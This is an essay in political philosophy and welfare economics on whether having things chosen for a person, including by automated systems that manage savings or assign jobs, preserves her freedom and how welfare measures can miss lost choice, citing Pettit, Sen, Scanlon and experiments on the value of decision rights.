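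Pettit defends the last part of his definition with the case of an oil-rich potentate who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on his poor subjects. He hires excellent teachers, subsidises helicopters for public travel and flies the seriously ill to the best hospitals abroad. He doesn't force anyone to use these services, so his subjects' preferences are decisive whatever their content, but only because he allows it. In a second version, his subjects can secure their benefits by flattering him and his favourites. If dependence on favour did not matter, they could make themselves free by learning to enjoy flattering him, much as the prisoner could by learning to enjoy his cell. Pettit grants that flattering the potentate may be better than starving, but denies that it is freedom.

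This requirement links Sen's theory to the republican idea of freedom as non-domination, which Pettit has defended elsewhere. On this view, a person is unfree if somebody has the power to interfere arbitrarily with her choices, even if he never uses it, so a servant with a kind master is unfree. According to Pettit, reformers such as Jeremy Bentham replaced this older ideal with the absence of interference, which let them regard women and servants as free without demanding an upheaval in family and employment law.

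Sen did not accept the requirement that a capability be independent of other people's favour. Begon reports Sen's example of two women, one disabled and able to leave her house whenever she wants because kind volunteers always help her, the other with servants who must obey her. Sen thinks both have the capability to go out. Begon replies that the first woman cannot be certain of keeping her freedom, and that a government should not leave people having to court anybody's goodwill. Sen and Begon both seem to have a point. If volunteers have come every day for ten years, it would be strange to say that the woman cannot go out, but she may still hesitate to quarrel with them. Pettit can allow for this, because he accepts that independence of favour comes in degrees, according to how hard it is for others to impose their will, and nobody has it completely, since even servants can resign.

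### Control held in reserve

As stated so far, Pettit's definition might require a person to watch everyone who acts for her. He avoids this with the idea of virtual control. A person has virtual control over an arrangement when she goes along with it only because it serves her preferences, and would revise it if it stopped doing so. For example, a rider may leave the reins slack while her horse takes the familiar road home, and pick them up only if it turns off. She still controls where they go, even though she does nothing for most of the journey.

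Pettit's later chapter, *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* (2009), treats the distinction between active and virtual control as independent of the one between direct and indirect control. When a shopper buys the same bread every week out of habit, her control is direct because she makes each purchase herself, and virtual because her preference for good bread would interrupt the habit only if the bread got worse. If she lets a neighbour buy the bread and would step in only if it got worse, her control is still virtual but now indirect.

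Pettit uses this idea to explain how citizens can have some control over a government they rarely think about. Rulers may avoid a policy because they fear how people would react. Consumer groups or women's organisations may press the interests of people who never attend a meeting, provided those people accept this representation because it serves them. Laws may also bind the legislators themselves, so that they suffer from whatever harms the public. None of this requires much effort from the average citizen, so Cohen's charge of athleticism fails. But Pettit himself says this control only approximates indirect freedom, at a very modest level and in a collective form.

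### A system that manages savings

Begon remarks that machines could replace the servants in Sen's example. The definition of a decisive preference does not depend on the feelings of whoever carries it out, so it can apply directly to a machine. Suppose Jill has begun to save, and an automated system invests the money for her. She wants it all in government bonds. She knows that shares would probably leave her richer at sixty-five, but she dislikes risk and is willing to accept a lower expected return to avoid it. In each of the following versions, the system buys the bonds and her account statements look the same.

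In the first version, the system buys the same investments for every customer. Its forecasts happen to favour bonds, so Jill gets bonds, which is what she wants. A desire theorist can say that this is good for her because her desire is satisfied. But she would have the same bonds if she had wanted shares, so her preference has no effect on what the system buys. Even if the forecasts favoured bonds for ten years and her desire was satisfied throughout, she would have no more control over her investments.

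In the second version, the system asks Jill what she wants and buys bonds because she says so. But its designers built it to carry out only wishes they consider prudent. If she had asked to put a fifth of her money into a friend's bakery, it would have bought a mixed fund instead. Her wish now makes some difference, but she was lucky to want something the designers approved of. How serious this is depends on what they exclude. No system can offer every investment, and Pettit accepts that independence of content also comes in degrees. A firm that merely refuses to handle bakeries leaves Jill with much more control than one that overrules everything except bonds.

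Suppose Jill also tells the system in January to wait a week before obeying any order to sell during a crash. When prices crash in October, she orders a sale and the system refuses. Pettit allows for higher-order preferences about when an ordinary preference should prevail, so the refusal may carry out her will. But she may have changed her mind since January for a good reason, such as losing her job, and the requirement that her preference be decisive could refer to either preference. Bratman's theory would favour the January instruction if it expressed a policy she still holds.

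In the third version, the system would carry out any lawful wish, including the one about the bakery, but only as long as the provider allows it. The contract lets the provider rewrite Jill's instructions or freeze her account at any time without giving a reason. It has never done either, and she thinks it probably never will. Sen could say that she is able to invest as she likes, just as the woman with the volunteers is able to go out. But Jill may delete a bad review before she posts it, in case the provider takes offence. For Pettit, she is in the same position as the potentate's subjects. A more generous provider would not change that, but a contract she could enforce in court would do much to change it.

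In the fourth version, Jill has such a contract, and she can also see every trade and the instruction behind it, change the instructions, and close the account without a penalty. She checks the account carefully for the first few months and then only once each spring. As long as she would notice if the system began buying shares, and would then correct it or stop using it, she has virtual control over her savings during the eleven months when she doesn't think about them.

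A right to inspect and leave does not by itself give Jill virtual control, which requires that the arrangement last only because it serves her. If she never opens the statements, cannot understand them, or would put up with almost anything to avoid the paperwork of leaving, the arrangement may last through inertia while the system buys things she would hate. Other customers might notice the problem and force the firm to correct it, as citizens might with the police, but this would help Jill only if they wanted the same thing as she did.

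### A system that shapes the wish

Suppose the fourth system also sends Jill a weekly newsletter. The firm makes most of its money from its own bond fund, and has found that people who read about past market crashes are more likely to buy the fund. So it fills the newsletter with stories about real crashes. Jill used to be keen on shares. After two years of newsletters, she firmly wants the bond fund, and the system buys it for her.

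Jill's preference is decisive under every part of Pettit's definition. The system buys the fund because she wants it and would buy shares if she asked for them, and the contract protects her from the firm's whims. The argument about the prisoner does not help her either, because a prisoner who has learned to like his cell is still locked in, whereas Jill can leave whenever she wants but no longer wants to. Her virtual control is also worth less than it seems, because she would rely on preferences the firm had cultivated to judge whether the arrangement still served her.

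Every part of the definition concerns how a preference leads to its result, while the newsletter affects how Jill came to have the preference. Pettit's extended account of non-domination has the same limit, since it forbids arbitrary interference in the processes by which preferences take effect. Pettit does count manipulation of the will as interference, so a republican could object to the firm's unchecked power over what Jill comes to want. But the republican would then need an account of which influences are manipulative, and theories of autonomy face the same difficulty with implanted desires.

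Begon partly fills the gap by adding conditions on how a preference arises. The person must form it without coercion, know the relevant facts, be in a clear emotional state, avoid mistaken reasoning and think carefully. Begon warns that if endorsing something meant only that nobody forced it on a person, victims of brainwashing could count as endorsing what their captors wanted. The conditions exclude cruder versions of the newsletter. If the firm conceals its fees, Jill does not know the relevant facts, and if it frightens her into buying, she is not in a clear emotional state.

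But the firm might disclose its fees and send calm, accurate articles, which Jill reads with care. An honest adviser who had seen several crashes might recommend the same articles, and nobody would accuse him of taking over her will. One difference is that the firm would have sent cheerful articles about shares if shares had paid it better, whereas the adviser chooses what he thinks she needs to know. This makes the firm's influence suspicious, but Jill's preference may still be her own. She may learn how the firm chose the articles, reconsider, and decide that she learned something true from them about how much risk she can stand.

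### Authorship or protected good fortune

Even if nobody has tampered with a person's preferences, it is disputable whether indirect control makes her the author of what happens. Pettit, in a later remark quoted by Begon, places the person's preference "at the origin of a causal sequence" leading to the outcome. She seems to be the author if that only requires the outcome to come from her own judgment and values. A man who dictates a letter is its author even though his secretary types it, and the unconscious patient's doctors seem to have done something similar for him.

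Those who think liberty consists in choosing will reply that the patient dictated nothing while he was unconscious and was simply lucky in his doctors, or in the laws that bound them. Pettit's definition can be read as a description of unusually secure luck, since it concerns whether a person would still get what she wanted if her wishes changed or if powerful people became less kind. Both kinds of security are valuable, but someone could have both without deciding anything, which is perhaps why Pettit speaks of "passive empowerment".

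Begon describes a case in which people have the security without the authorship. One potentate sets up schools and hospitals and keeps control of them, while another hands his to an independent body he cannot influence. The second potentate's subjects no longer depend on his favour, and Begon takes Pettit to be committed to calling them free. But they had no part in deciding whether to have these institutions, and Begon thinks they therefore lack an important kind of freedom. The proposed remedy is democratic control, with everybody's preferences counting equally. This would make the subjects joint authors of their health service, though any one of them might have voted against it and would have had hardly any effect on the result.

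Begon also answers Cohen's dilemma directly. A windfall can improve a person's life without making her freer, so one can hold that freedom requires control and still accept that the baby and the man on the drip benefit. Governments should promote control because they owe people respect as agents, not because control is the only thing that is good for them. This seems better than stretching "freedom" to cover every benefit. But Begon agrees with Pettit that a decisive preference is enough for control, even if the person is unconscious, and so faces the same question of whether that control amounts to authorship.

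The answer may depend on whether the person had already made a judgment for others to carry out. Imagine two unconscious patients. One thought about a treatment for years and left written instructions refusing it. The other never considered it, but his sister knows him very well and correctly predicts that he would refuse. The law requires the doctors to follow the first patient's instructions and the sister's prediction about the second, whether the result is treatment or refusal. If a preference is a disposition to choose, as Pettit defines it, the two patients have the same indirect control. But the first patient made a decision that the doctors carried out, while the second only had values that could have led to one, and his sister worked out what it would have been.

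A defender of indirect control may object that this asks too much, because people make many direct choices without thinking and we still call those choices theirs. They are, but someone who chooses without thinking could have stopped to think, and might have surprised everyone who knew her. The second patient had no such chance. If both men recover, only the first can say that he decided to refuse the treatment, although the second can say that he would have wanted to refuse it.

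## How a measure of welfare can miss a loss of choice

A person with indirect control may get exactly what she would have chosen. An economist who judges how well off she is only by what she got ignores who chose it and whether there were alternatives. Sen criticises economists for valuing a budget set in this way. A budget set is every bundle of goods a shopper can afford at current prices. Suppose a shopper with £20 would buy bread, cheese and a bottle of wine. If every other bundle disappeared from the shops, she would still buy that one, and in standard consumer theory, she would be exactly as well off as before.

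Sen grants that this view is easy to understand if having choices is worth nothing in itself. But he thinks economists often also assume that the shopper's freedom cannot have changed because her purchase has not. This does not follow, because how much freedom she has is a separate question from how much it matters to her well-being. An economist could consistently say that she has lost nearly all her freedom as a shopper and that this does her no harm, but he would need a way to measure her freedom separately from what she buys.

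### Three ways to rank option sets

Foster compares several such measures. To see how they differ, suppose Jill can either choose for herself from set A, which contains an engineering job, a teaching job and a nursing job, or take set B, which contains only a better engineering job that an automated system has found for her. She doesn't yet know whether she will care most about building things (preference 1) or working with people (preference 2). The table gives illustrative values for each job.

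| Job | Set | Value under preference 1 | Value under preference 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's engineering post | B | 12 | 5 |
| Engineering | A | 10 | 3 |
| Teaching | A | 7 | 9 |
| Nursing | A | 4 | 6 |

The indirect utility ranking values a set by its best element, as consumer theory does. Under preference 1, it ranks B above A, by 12 to 10. Teaching and nursing add nothing to A's value, so Jill could lose both and A would still be worth 10. Foster points out that this way of valuing a set assumes the person herself will choose from it, and choose well. If a mortal enemy were choosing for Jill, A would be worth only 4 to her, and adding a fourth option could only lower that value or leave it unchanged.

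The cardinality ranking counts options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, derived it from three axioms:

1. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
2. All sets with only one option offer the same amount of freedom.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing one that they share, does not change how they rank.

Jill's case shows how these axioms lead to counting options. By the second axiom, the system's post on its own offers as much freedom as the engineering job on its own. Engineering and teaching together offer more freedom than engineering alone, so they also offer more than the post. Teaching and nursing together offer more than teaching alone, and adding engineering to both sides preserves that ranking, so A offers more than engineering and teaching. A, with three options, therefore offers more freedom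 than B, with one, however good the post is.

Foster favors comparing sets under each of the preferences a person might turn out to have, an approach he first set out in *Notes on Effective Freedom*. One set has more effective freedom than another if its best option is at least as good under every possible preference and better under at least one. This ranking cannot compare A and B, because B has the better job under preference 1 and A has the better job under preference 2.

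Foster's measure of effective freedom can sometimes compare sets of options even when a person's possible preferences are completely opposed. In one of Foster's examples, Kamala sometimes wants films with a lot of dancing and no fights, and sometimes the reverse, so she ranks all the films in opposite orders depending on her mood. A choice between the film with the most dancing and the film with the most fighting still gives her more effective freedom than a choice between two mixed films, because it includes her favourite in either mood.

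The result depends on how many preferences we treat as possible. If Jill could only have preference 1, effective freedom would be the same as indirect utility, and B would rank higher. If she could have any preference, one set would rank above another only if it contained every option in the other and at least one more. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) proves a related result for mechanisms, which are rules, such as voting systems, that turn people's preferences into outcomes. If people's preferences can vary widely enough, one mechanism always gives someone a larger option set than another if and only if it gives her higher welfare whatever she and everyone else prefer. A welfare measure can therefore detect a loss of options if it covers all the preferences people might have, but it can miss the loss if it covers only the preferences they actually have.

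### Better prediction and the value of keeping options open

The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that a measure of freedom was of no practical use unless it could compare any two sets. He therefore gave each possible preference a probability and valued a set by the expected value of its best element. If Jill has probability *p* of turning out to have preference 1, then A is worth 10*p* + 9(1 − *p*), or 9 + *p*, and B is worth 12*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 + 7*p*. B is worth more when *p* is greater than 2/3. If the two preferences are equally likely, she should keep A, because it is worth 9.5 and B is worth 8.5.

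This assumes that Jill will learn her preference before she has to take a job. If she had to commit first, she could not choose teaching under preference 2 and engineering under preference 1. Her best choice from A would be either teaching, worth 9 − 2*p*, or engineering, which is always worth 2 less than the post. The post would be better than both if *p* were greater than 4/9. Much of A's value to her therefore comes from being able to choose after she learns her preference.

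Economists call this chance "option value." To isolate it, suppose the system could add its post to Jill's other three jobs instead of replacing them.

| Probability of preference 1 | Set A | Set B | All four jobs | Gain from keeping A as well as B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 9.67 | 9.67 | 11 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 11.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 9.99 | 11.93 | 11.97 | 0.04 |
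| 1 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The gain is 4(1 − *p*), so it shrinks as the evidence that Jill will want to build things gets stronger. If the evidence pointed towards preference 2 instead, the system could assign her to teaching, and the value of keeping the other jobs open would shrink in the same way. Foster concludes more generally that once someone's preference is fixed and known, the options she would not choose lose this kind of value.

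Option value protects against mistakes about what Jill wants, so it can be a strong practical reason for leaving her several jobs to choose from. A system may be 90% sure of preference 1 when the evidence justifies only 50%, and will then replace a set worth 9.5 with one worth 8.5. But option value cannot replace an intrinsic value of choosing. If it could, choosing her own career would matter less to Jill each time a company improved its software, and would not matter at all if the software were perfect.

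### The concealment argument

Suppose a public employment office used to let a thousand graduates choose their jobs, and the jobs were worth 10 to them on average. The office then lets a system assign the jobs, and the average rises to 12. The office's annual report announces a 20% improvement. Every figure in it is correct, and nobody could tell from the figures that the graduates had stopped choosing. The general argument is:

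1. The measure records only the results people get.
2. Delegating decisions to a good system improves those results.
3. What people lose when they stop choosing is not a result.
4. So the measure rises while the loss goes unrecorded.

The second premise is often false, since many systems choose badly. But the argument is about systems that choose well, and the better they choose, the harder the loss of choice is to notice among the gains. People may still feel it. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of negotiations in which people could use AI advisers or delegates, tentatively suggests that losing control of a decision may put people off more than the extra money attracts them. Their reluctance would look like a mistake if only earnings were measured. Some participants had a different objection, however. One said "I don't trust AI bots", which sounds like a worry about results.

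Not every measure fits the first premise. The model in *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), a paper on taxing people who delegate to AI agents, evaluates a person's welfare using the action taken, her preferences and the feasible alternatives together. But an economist may consider the alternatives only to check whether the agent picked the best one. If it did, he may still give no weight to whether she could have chosen any of the others.

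Sen gives a reason to reject the third premise. Choosing can itself be one of the things a person achieves in her life, and in that case she achieves less when she loses the choice. He also suggests including the choice in the description of the result, writing *x*/*S* for choosing *x* from the set *S*. If Jill takes the ordinary engineering job from A, her result is engineering/A. If someone removes teaching and nursing first, she still becomes an engineer, but her result is now engineering/{engineering}. A measure of results described this way could reflect the change.

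The notation helps explain choices that seem puzzling when described in the ordinary way. Sen imagines choosing to read *The Times* when he could read any newspaper or none. If the government insisted that people read only *The Times*, he might read another paper, and if it banned the others, he might stop reading newspapers altogether. Economists usually assume that someone who picks an option from a large set will also pick it from any smaller set that still contains it. By giving up newspapers after the ban, he would break this rule without being irrational.

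Once the set is part of the description, he no longer breaks the rule, but nobody else could break it either, because no option ever appears in two different sets. Sen accepts that the rule then excludes no choices. This is a problem for economists, who use such rules to work out what people value from what they choose. The notation also doesn't show how much worse engineering/{engineering} is than engineering/A. So Sen shows that a measure of results could include the loss of choice, but the employment office would have to decide how much weight to give the loss before it could put a figure in its report.

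### When people come to want what they get

The office's report was accurate about what the graduates wanted but missed their loss of choice. A measure of welfare can also miss such a loss when people's wants change. Suppose Jill has preference 2, so teaching is worth 9 to her and the system's post only 5, and the system places her in the post anyway. She is unhappy at first. After some years she stops thinking about teaching and comes to care about her work, until she has preference 1. An economist who surveys her then will find her in a job worth 12 to her and see no sign that she lost anything.

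Philosophers call preferences that shift in this way adapted preferences. Sen's poor and overworked man who has learned to be content is one example. Sen also describes a man with a physical disability who has come to terms with being unable to move about freely. Asking whether this man is happy could miss his loss, and so could counting his possessions, since he may own the same bicycle as his neighbour but be unable to ride it. Sen proposes looking at what the man is able to do, which does not improve just because he comes to accept his situation.

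But it would be insulting to assume that everyone who has a change of heart has merely adapted to a lack of options. Jill may have learned something about engineering that she could not have known at twenty-two. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster compared people who adapt to the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. He suggested that one difference between adapting and learning is how people respond when the option comes back. If Jill takes a teaching job as soon as someone offers her one, she had probably only adapted. She has more likely learned something if she has tried both jobs and stays in engineering. The test is imperfect, because after twenty years she may have adapted so thoroughly that she would turn down anything else.

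Adaptation also complicates success in prediction, since the probability *p* can approach 1 either because the system learns what Jill wants or because she comes to want what it gives her. The value of keeping her options open shrinks equally in both cases, and effective freedom does not distinguish them either. Foster says that his ranking leaves open how an uncertain preference gets settled, whether by nature, the person's mother or the person herself. He adds that this may matter when we judge the process by which she chose. A system that shaped her preference, like the firm with the newsletter about market crashes, would raise the same concern.

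### Counting options, and the burden of having them

Economists may reply that the usual measures leave out lost options because nobody has found a sensible way to include them. Counting options is a poor way. A firm could give Jill a hundred more options by advertising the same post with a hundred different start dates, and she would be far freer under the cardinality ranking. Pattanaik and Xu themselves describe the counting principle as naive. Foster attributes the problem to the axiom that all sets with only one option offer equal freedom, which implies that a woman who can only be a civil engineer is as free as one who can only be a servant. He shows that weakening the other two axioms does not help much, because the only rankings left either count options up to some limit or treat all sets alike.

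A measure can combine the number of options with their quality. *On compromising freedom of choice* (2025) notes that someone with many varied but poor options may feel that she has fewer opportunities than someone with a few good ones. It proposes a measure with an adjustable setting. At one end of the range, the best options dominate, as they do in the indirect utility ranking. But somebody has to choose the setting. Foster says that hybrid measures in general look ad hoc until someone explains why options that a person will never choose are valuable to her. I think he is right that the explanation has to come first. Still, the lack of a good unit for measuring choice does not show that nothing has been lost.

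Gerald Dworkin questioned whether having fewer options is a loss at all. In his essay "Is More Choice Better than Less?" (1982), he argued that an extra option can make a person worse off. He was opposing the assumption, explained in Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, that she gains if she wants the option and can ignore it if she doesn't. Dworkin said that deciding takes time and effort, and that an option changes her situation even if she turns it down, because other people can now hold her responsible for not choosing it. For example, before there were prenatal tests, nobody could ask a couple why they had not taken one.

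The psychological evidence that choice can be a burden is mixed. In a well-known 2000 experiment, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper found that shoppers who saw a display of 24 jams were much less likely to buy one than shoppers who saw six. But when Benjamin Scheibehenne and two colleagues later combined the available studies, the average effect of offering more options was close to zero. The effect seems to depend on the setting, and people who know a subject well often do better with more choice. *Do We Have Too Much Choice?* argues that neither the psychological evidence nor broader social trends support the view that societies should stop expanding choice once people have enough of it.

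Even if choosing is a burden only for some people, that burden affects the concealment argument. The employment office's report omits both the choices that the graduates lost to the system and the months of worry that it spared some of them. A measure of results alone can therefore miss a benefit of not choosing as easily as it can miss a loss.

Dworkin thought that being recognized as a creature capable of making choices matters in itself, but having any particular option does not. This view explains how Jill could have a complaint that does not depend on how many options she has. If nursing dropped out of A because the local hospital closed, she would have one option fewer but no complaint of this kind. If the office assigned her a job without asking, it would have treated her as someone whose judgment did not count, even if she had only one suitable job to begin with.

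### A welfare measure that includes autonomy

A welfarist can accept everything so far and say that the employment office used a bad measure. If autonomy is good for people, as some objective lists have it, the office should have included it. In Jill's case this is easy to do on paper. Suppose she has preference 1 and choosing her own job is worth 3 to her. Then the engineering job she would have chosen from A is worth 13, the assigned post is worth 12, and the measure falls when the system takes over. If choosing is worth only 1, the figures are 11 and 12, so the measure rises. On the welfarist's view that is correct, but anyone who sees only the total will still not know that she lost something. To show the loss, the office would have to publish the value of the job and the value of choosing it separately.

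Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, works out what including autonomy would mean for a whole economy in which AI systems act with varying degrees of independence. The paper starts from the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. Under this theorem, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, if markets are complete, everyone takes prices as given, and some small change could always make a person slightly better off. Economists often cite the theorem in defence of markets. Perrier argues that it rests on the unstated assumptions that the people whose welfare counts make their own decisions, with preferences that the market did not create, and that everything else in the economy is a tool.

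In Perrier's model, a person's welfare is a function *W*(*x*, *r*, *s*). Here *x* is what she consumes, *r* is her autonomy-related rights, such as a right to refuse a placement, and *s* is the institutional background, including the rules on delegation, manipulation and the checking of claims. An outcome is autonomy-Pareto efficient if no feasible alternative under the same institutions would raise *W* for somebody without lowering it for anybody else. The theorem says that a competitive equilibrium has this property if seven assumptions hold:

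1. The rules settle whose welfare counts before trading begins.
2. Every right that affects welfare has a price, or else the institutions assign or protect it.
3. An AI delegate has the same objective as the person it acts for, or an added cost for the difference leads it to choose what is best for her.
4. Nobody can manipulate another person's autonomy, beliefs or preferences without paying for it or answering to some rule.
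5. Prices or institutions cover the origin and quality of what people trade, who is liable for it, and whether AI systems are aligned with their users.
6. Everyone takes prices as given and does as well as they can within their budget, while the tools stay fixed.
7. Welfare varies continuously, and some small change in the priced goods or rights would always make a person better off.

The proof follows the classical one. Suppose some alternative were better for Jill and no worse for anyone else. Her share of it must cost more than her current bundle, or she would already have bought it, and everyone else's share must cost at least as much as what they have now. The alternative would then cost more in total than the equilibrium, but no feasible alternative does at equilibrium prices. Perrier's innovation is to include rights in the bundles along with bread and wine, so the total cost covers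 both.

The third assumption is the most likely to fail in Jill's case. A system that scores the post at 12 and the chosen job at 10, ignoring the 3 points she attaches to choosing, will give her the post and leave her 1 point worse off. Perrier shows that, under some technical conditions, such a loss cannot exceed the difference between the system's errors about the two options. The system is right about the post and undervalues the chosen job by 3, so Jill could lose at most 3 points. This limit helps designers who know roughly how wrong their system is, but it requires putting Jill's welfare and the system's scores on a common scale.

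Perrier considers the objection that economists need no new theorem, because someone who wants autonomy can already express that wish in her preferences, as she would a taste for wine. Perrier agrees that this works if her preferences are stable, informed and free of manipulation. But autonomy is also a condition for forming preferences, and satisfying a preference somebody induced in her is not the same as satisfying one she formed herself. This is why the fourth assumption is necessary. If a firm changes what Jill wants and pays nothing for it, the theorem no longer guarantees that the market outcome is efficient, even if every market clears and she is content with what she buys.

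A more important limitation for Jill than these technicalities is that the theorem compares outcomes only under the same institutions and holds fixed the rights they assign. Suppose a country's law lets the employment office place every graduate and gives none of them a right to refuse. An equilibrium under that law could be autonomy-Pareto efficient even though no graduate chose a job. Perrier acknowledges that an outcome that is efficient under one set of institutions may be worse than what another set would allow. To compare this law with another, an economist would have to know how much the graduates value choosing, which the theorem takes as given.

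## What deciding for oneself is worth, and the evidence

An economist could find out how much the graduates value choosing by asking what they would give up to keep the choice. The economist would also need to know why they value it, because some reasons for wanting to choose disappear when somebody else can choose better, while others remain. *The Significance of Choice*, Scanlon's 1986 Tanner Lectures, describes three reasons for wanting to choose. Scanlon doesn't claim that the list is complete or that the reasons never overlap.

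### Why people want to choose

When Scanlon orders dinner, he wants a meal he will enjoy, and his reaction to the menu is usually a good guide to which one that is. He calls this the predictive, or instrumental, value of choice. This value is lower if he is drunk or eager to impress his companions with his French. It also depends on who else could choose. In an exotic restaurant with sophisticated friends, he may like his meal better if one of them orders for him.

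Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though letting her choose would be the better way to get something she likes. A present he picks shows his feelings about her, his memory of what she likes and the time he was willing to spend. He calls this demonstrative value. For similar reasons, he wants to pick his own furniture and write his own lectures, although a decorator or a talented graduate student might do better. He feels this even more strongly about his career and how he lives. Choosing can also reveal something a person would rather keep private. If a friend and a stranger apply for the same job, Scanlon might prefer that somebody else decide, so that the result need not reflect how he weighs merit against loyalty.

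When competent adults normally make a decision for themselves, taking it away from one of them implies that she falls below the usual standard. Scanlon says a choice has symbolic value when having it avoids this implication. For example, he might order for himself in front of his sophisticated friends, and accept a worse dinner, to avoid publicly admitting how little he knows about food and wine.

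A system that predicts Jill's satisfaction better than she can removes the predictive value of choosing her own job, which is why the option value of her other jobs shrank as the evidence about her preference improved. Demonstrative value is harder to remove. Suppose a system learns Jill's taste and furnishes her flat exactly as she would have done. The furniture depends on her taste, but a guest who admired it would learn nothing about her imagination or effort, because she used neither. How much this matters depends on the decision. Nobody learns anything about her from her choice of printer paper, so she loses nothing by delegating it. Her choice of career can reveal a great deal about her, unless she is only deferring to the chieftain, in which case it mainly shows his influence.

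Symbolic value depends less on how accurate the system is than on whose decisions it makes. If the employment office lets the best graduates choose and places the rest, a graduate may find it humiliating to be among the rest, even if her post is good. If it places everyone, it does not rank any graduate below another. Nor does it need to insult them all, since people don't mind that a calculator is better at sums. This value could also weaken as customs change, because once most people let a system find their jobs, nobody will expect a competent adult to do it alone.

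Scanlon uses the three values to explain when a law may restrict people's choices for their own good. The case for such a law is strong when a bad choice would leave people much worse off, when the conditions they choose in make them poor judges, when the choice expresses little about them, and when so many people tend to get it wrong that the law does not single out any group as inferior. He regards the freedom to leave a seat belt off as trivial, though he knows others disagree. A law that assigned careers would be hard to justify by the same test, because a career is one of his examples of something people want to express who they are.

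He counts choice as part of a person's welfare, but he also thinks it gives people a claim on institutions, and that they can reasonably reject institutions that deny them choices that would have been easy to provide. He acknowledges that if choice is one good among others, it is unclear why officials shouldn't trade it for efficiency or security. His first answer is that people value choosing for its own sake. That is a good reason not to treat choice as a mere means, but it does not rule out a trade, because people also give up other things they value for their own sake.

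For Scanlon, the value of a choice to a particular person is the value she ought to put on it beforehand, given what she cares about and how well she is likely to choose, rather than the value she actually puts on it. Institutions seldom know this about each person, so they have to use rough standard values, such as treating it as very important that people decide whom they live with. Experiments can measure what people will pay for a choice, but that price will differ from the value Scanlon has in mind for anyone who misjudges how well they choose or how much they will later care.

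### The price of keeping a decision

People often keep a decision because they expect to make it better than anyone else would. Measuring the value of deciding for its own sake means separating it from that expectation. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) did this in two stages. In the first, a participant called the principal could keep a decision or delegate it to another participant, the agent. Whoever held the decision chose between two projects and paid for effort that made success more likely. The principal had to state the minimum effort she would require from the agent in order to delegate. At exactly that effort, she should be indifferent between delegating and keeping the decision.

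The principal's two options, keeping the decision or handing it over at her chosen threshold, each gave her particular chances of winning particular sums. In the second stage, the experimenters offered her the same chances and sums as two lotteries, with no decision to make, and measured the guaranteed payment she considered as good as each lottery. If she had cared only about the money, the two payments should have been equal. On average, principals valued the lottery that came from handing over the decision about 17% more than the other. They had therefore required better odds before letting somebody else decide, and the large majority did this to some extent.

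The decision in this experiment also affected the agent's earnings, so some principals may have enjoyed having power over another person. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, avoided this problem by using a quiz. Their 2012 working paper describes the design, which they tried on 108 people at the University of Delaware. Each participant had a partner who would take a different quiz. In the main version, the participant saw each question on both quizzes for 15 seconds and estimated how likely she or her partner was to get it right. She then made ten choices between two bets. One paid $20 if she answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid $20 if her partner answered one of his correctly.

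Suppose she thinks she has a 50% chance of answering her question correctly and her partner has a 55% chance of answering his. Betting on herself is then worth $10 on average and betting on him is worth $11, so if she bets on herself, she is paying a dollar for control. Because the calculation uses her own estimates, bets she makes on herself only because she overrates her chances do not count as paying for control.

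| Version and choices | Share who bet on themselves | Share if everyone had followed the better odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, all 813 choices | 59.9% | 56.3% |
| 2012, 234 choices where the odds differed by 10 points or less | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| 2014, all choices | 64.9% | 56.4% |

If participants had made accurate estimates and had no interest in control, they would have bet on themselves half the time. In the 2012 figures, overconfidence explains about two thirds of the excess over half, and the wish for control explains the rest. In both versions, the average premium is 8% to 15% of what participants could expect to earn from their bets.

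Participants varied widely around that average. By the more cautious of two methods in the working paper, 45 of the 69 participants who followed a consistent rule paid nothing for control, 18 paid about $3 on average, and six paid to avoid it. Even those who paid nothing were not indifferent to control, since 19 of the 26 who came across a tie between the two bets chose to bet on themselves every time. Jill is in a similar position when the assigned job and the chosen job are the same.

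Participants knew less about their partners than about themselves, so they might have been avoiding the unknown. To check this, Owens and colleagues gave one group of 26 people extra information, including the partner's score on a practice quiz and how often earlier participants had answered the partner's question correctly. The overall gap in that group almost vanished (59.7% against 59.3%), but the average premium per person was higher than in the groups that knew less. Owens and colleagues conclude that the wish for control is distinct from a dislike of the unknown. They may be right, but a few people could pull down the overall gap in such a small group, and settling the question would take a larger sample.

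A participant who bet on her partner still made that decision herself, but the result no longer depended on her own performance. The quiz measures something close to what the doctor would lose by letting Nozick's result machine cure her patients. It is less informative about Jill, who might perform brilliantly in a job she did not choose. The stakes were also only $20, and if Scanlon is right that people care far more about choosing a career than a meal, we can infer little from a premium of 8% to 15% on a quiz question about what Jill would sacrifice to choose her own job.

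Owens and colleagues distinguish between people who lose money because they overrate themselves and people who lose the same amount because they want to rely on themselves. This matters for welfare because the first group has made a mistake and is probably worse off for it, while the second may have bought something they value. An official who saw only that graduates turned down the better-paid posts his system found for them could not tell which reason they had.

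### Algorithms that people can adjust

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept help from a machine if they kept some say in the result. In their first study, 288 people predicted high-school students' percentile ranks on a standardised test and could earn more by being accurate. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among those who could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use them, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

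A second study with 816 people reduced the permitted change to as little as 2 percentiles. Even with the 2-percentile limit, 68% chose the model, compared with 47% of those who could not change its predictions. People also earned more when they could adjust the predictions, because more of them used the model and it predicted better than they did.

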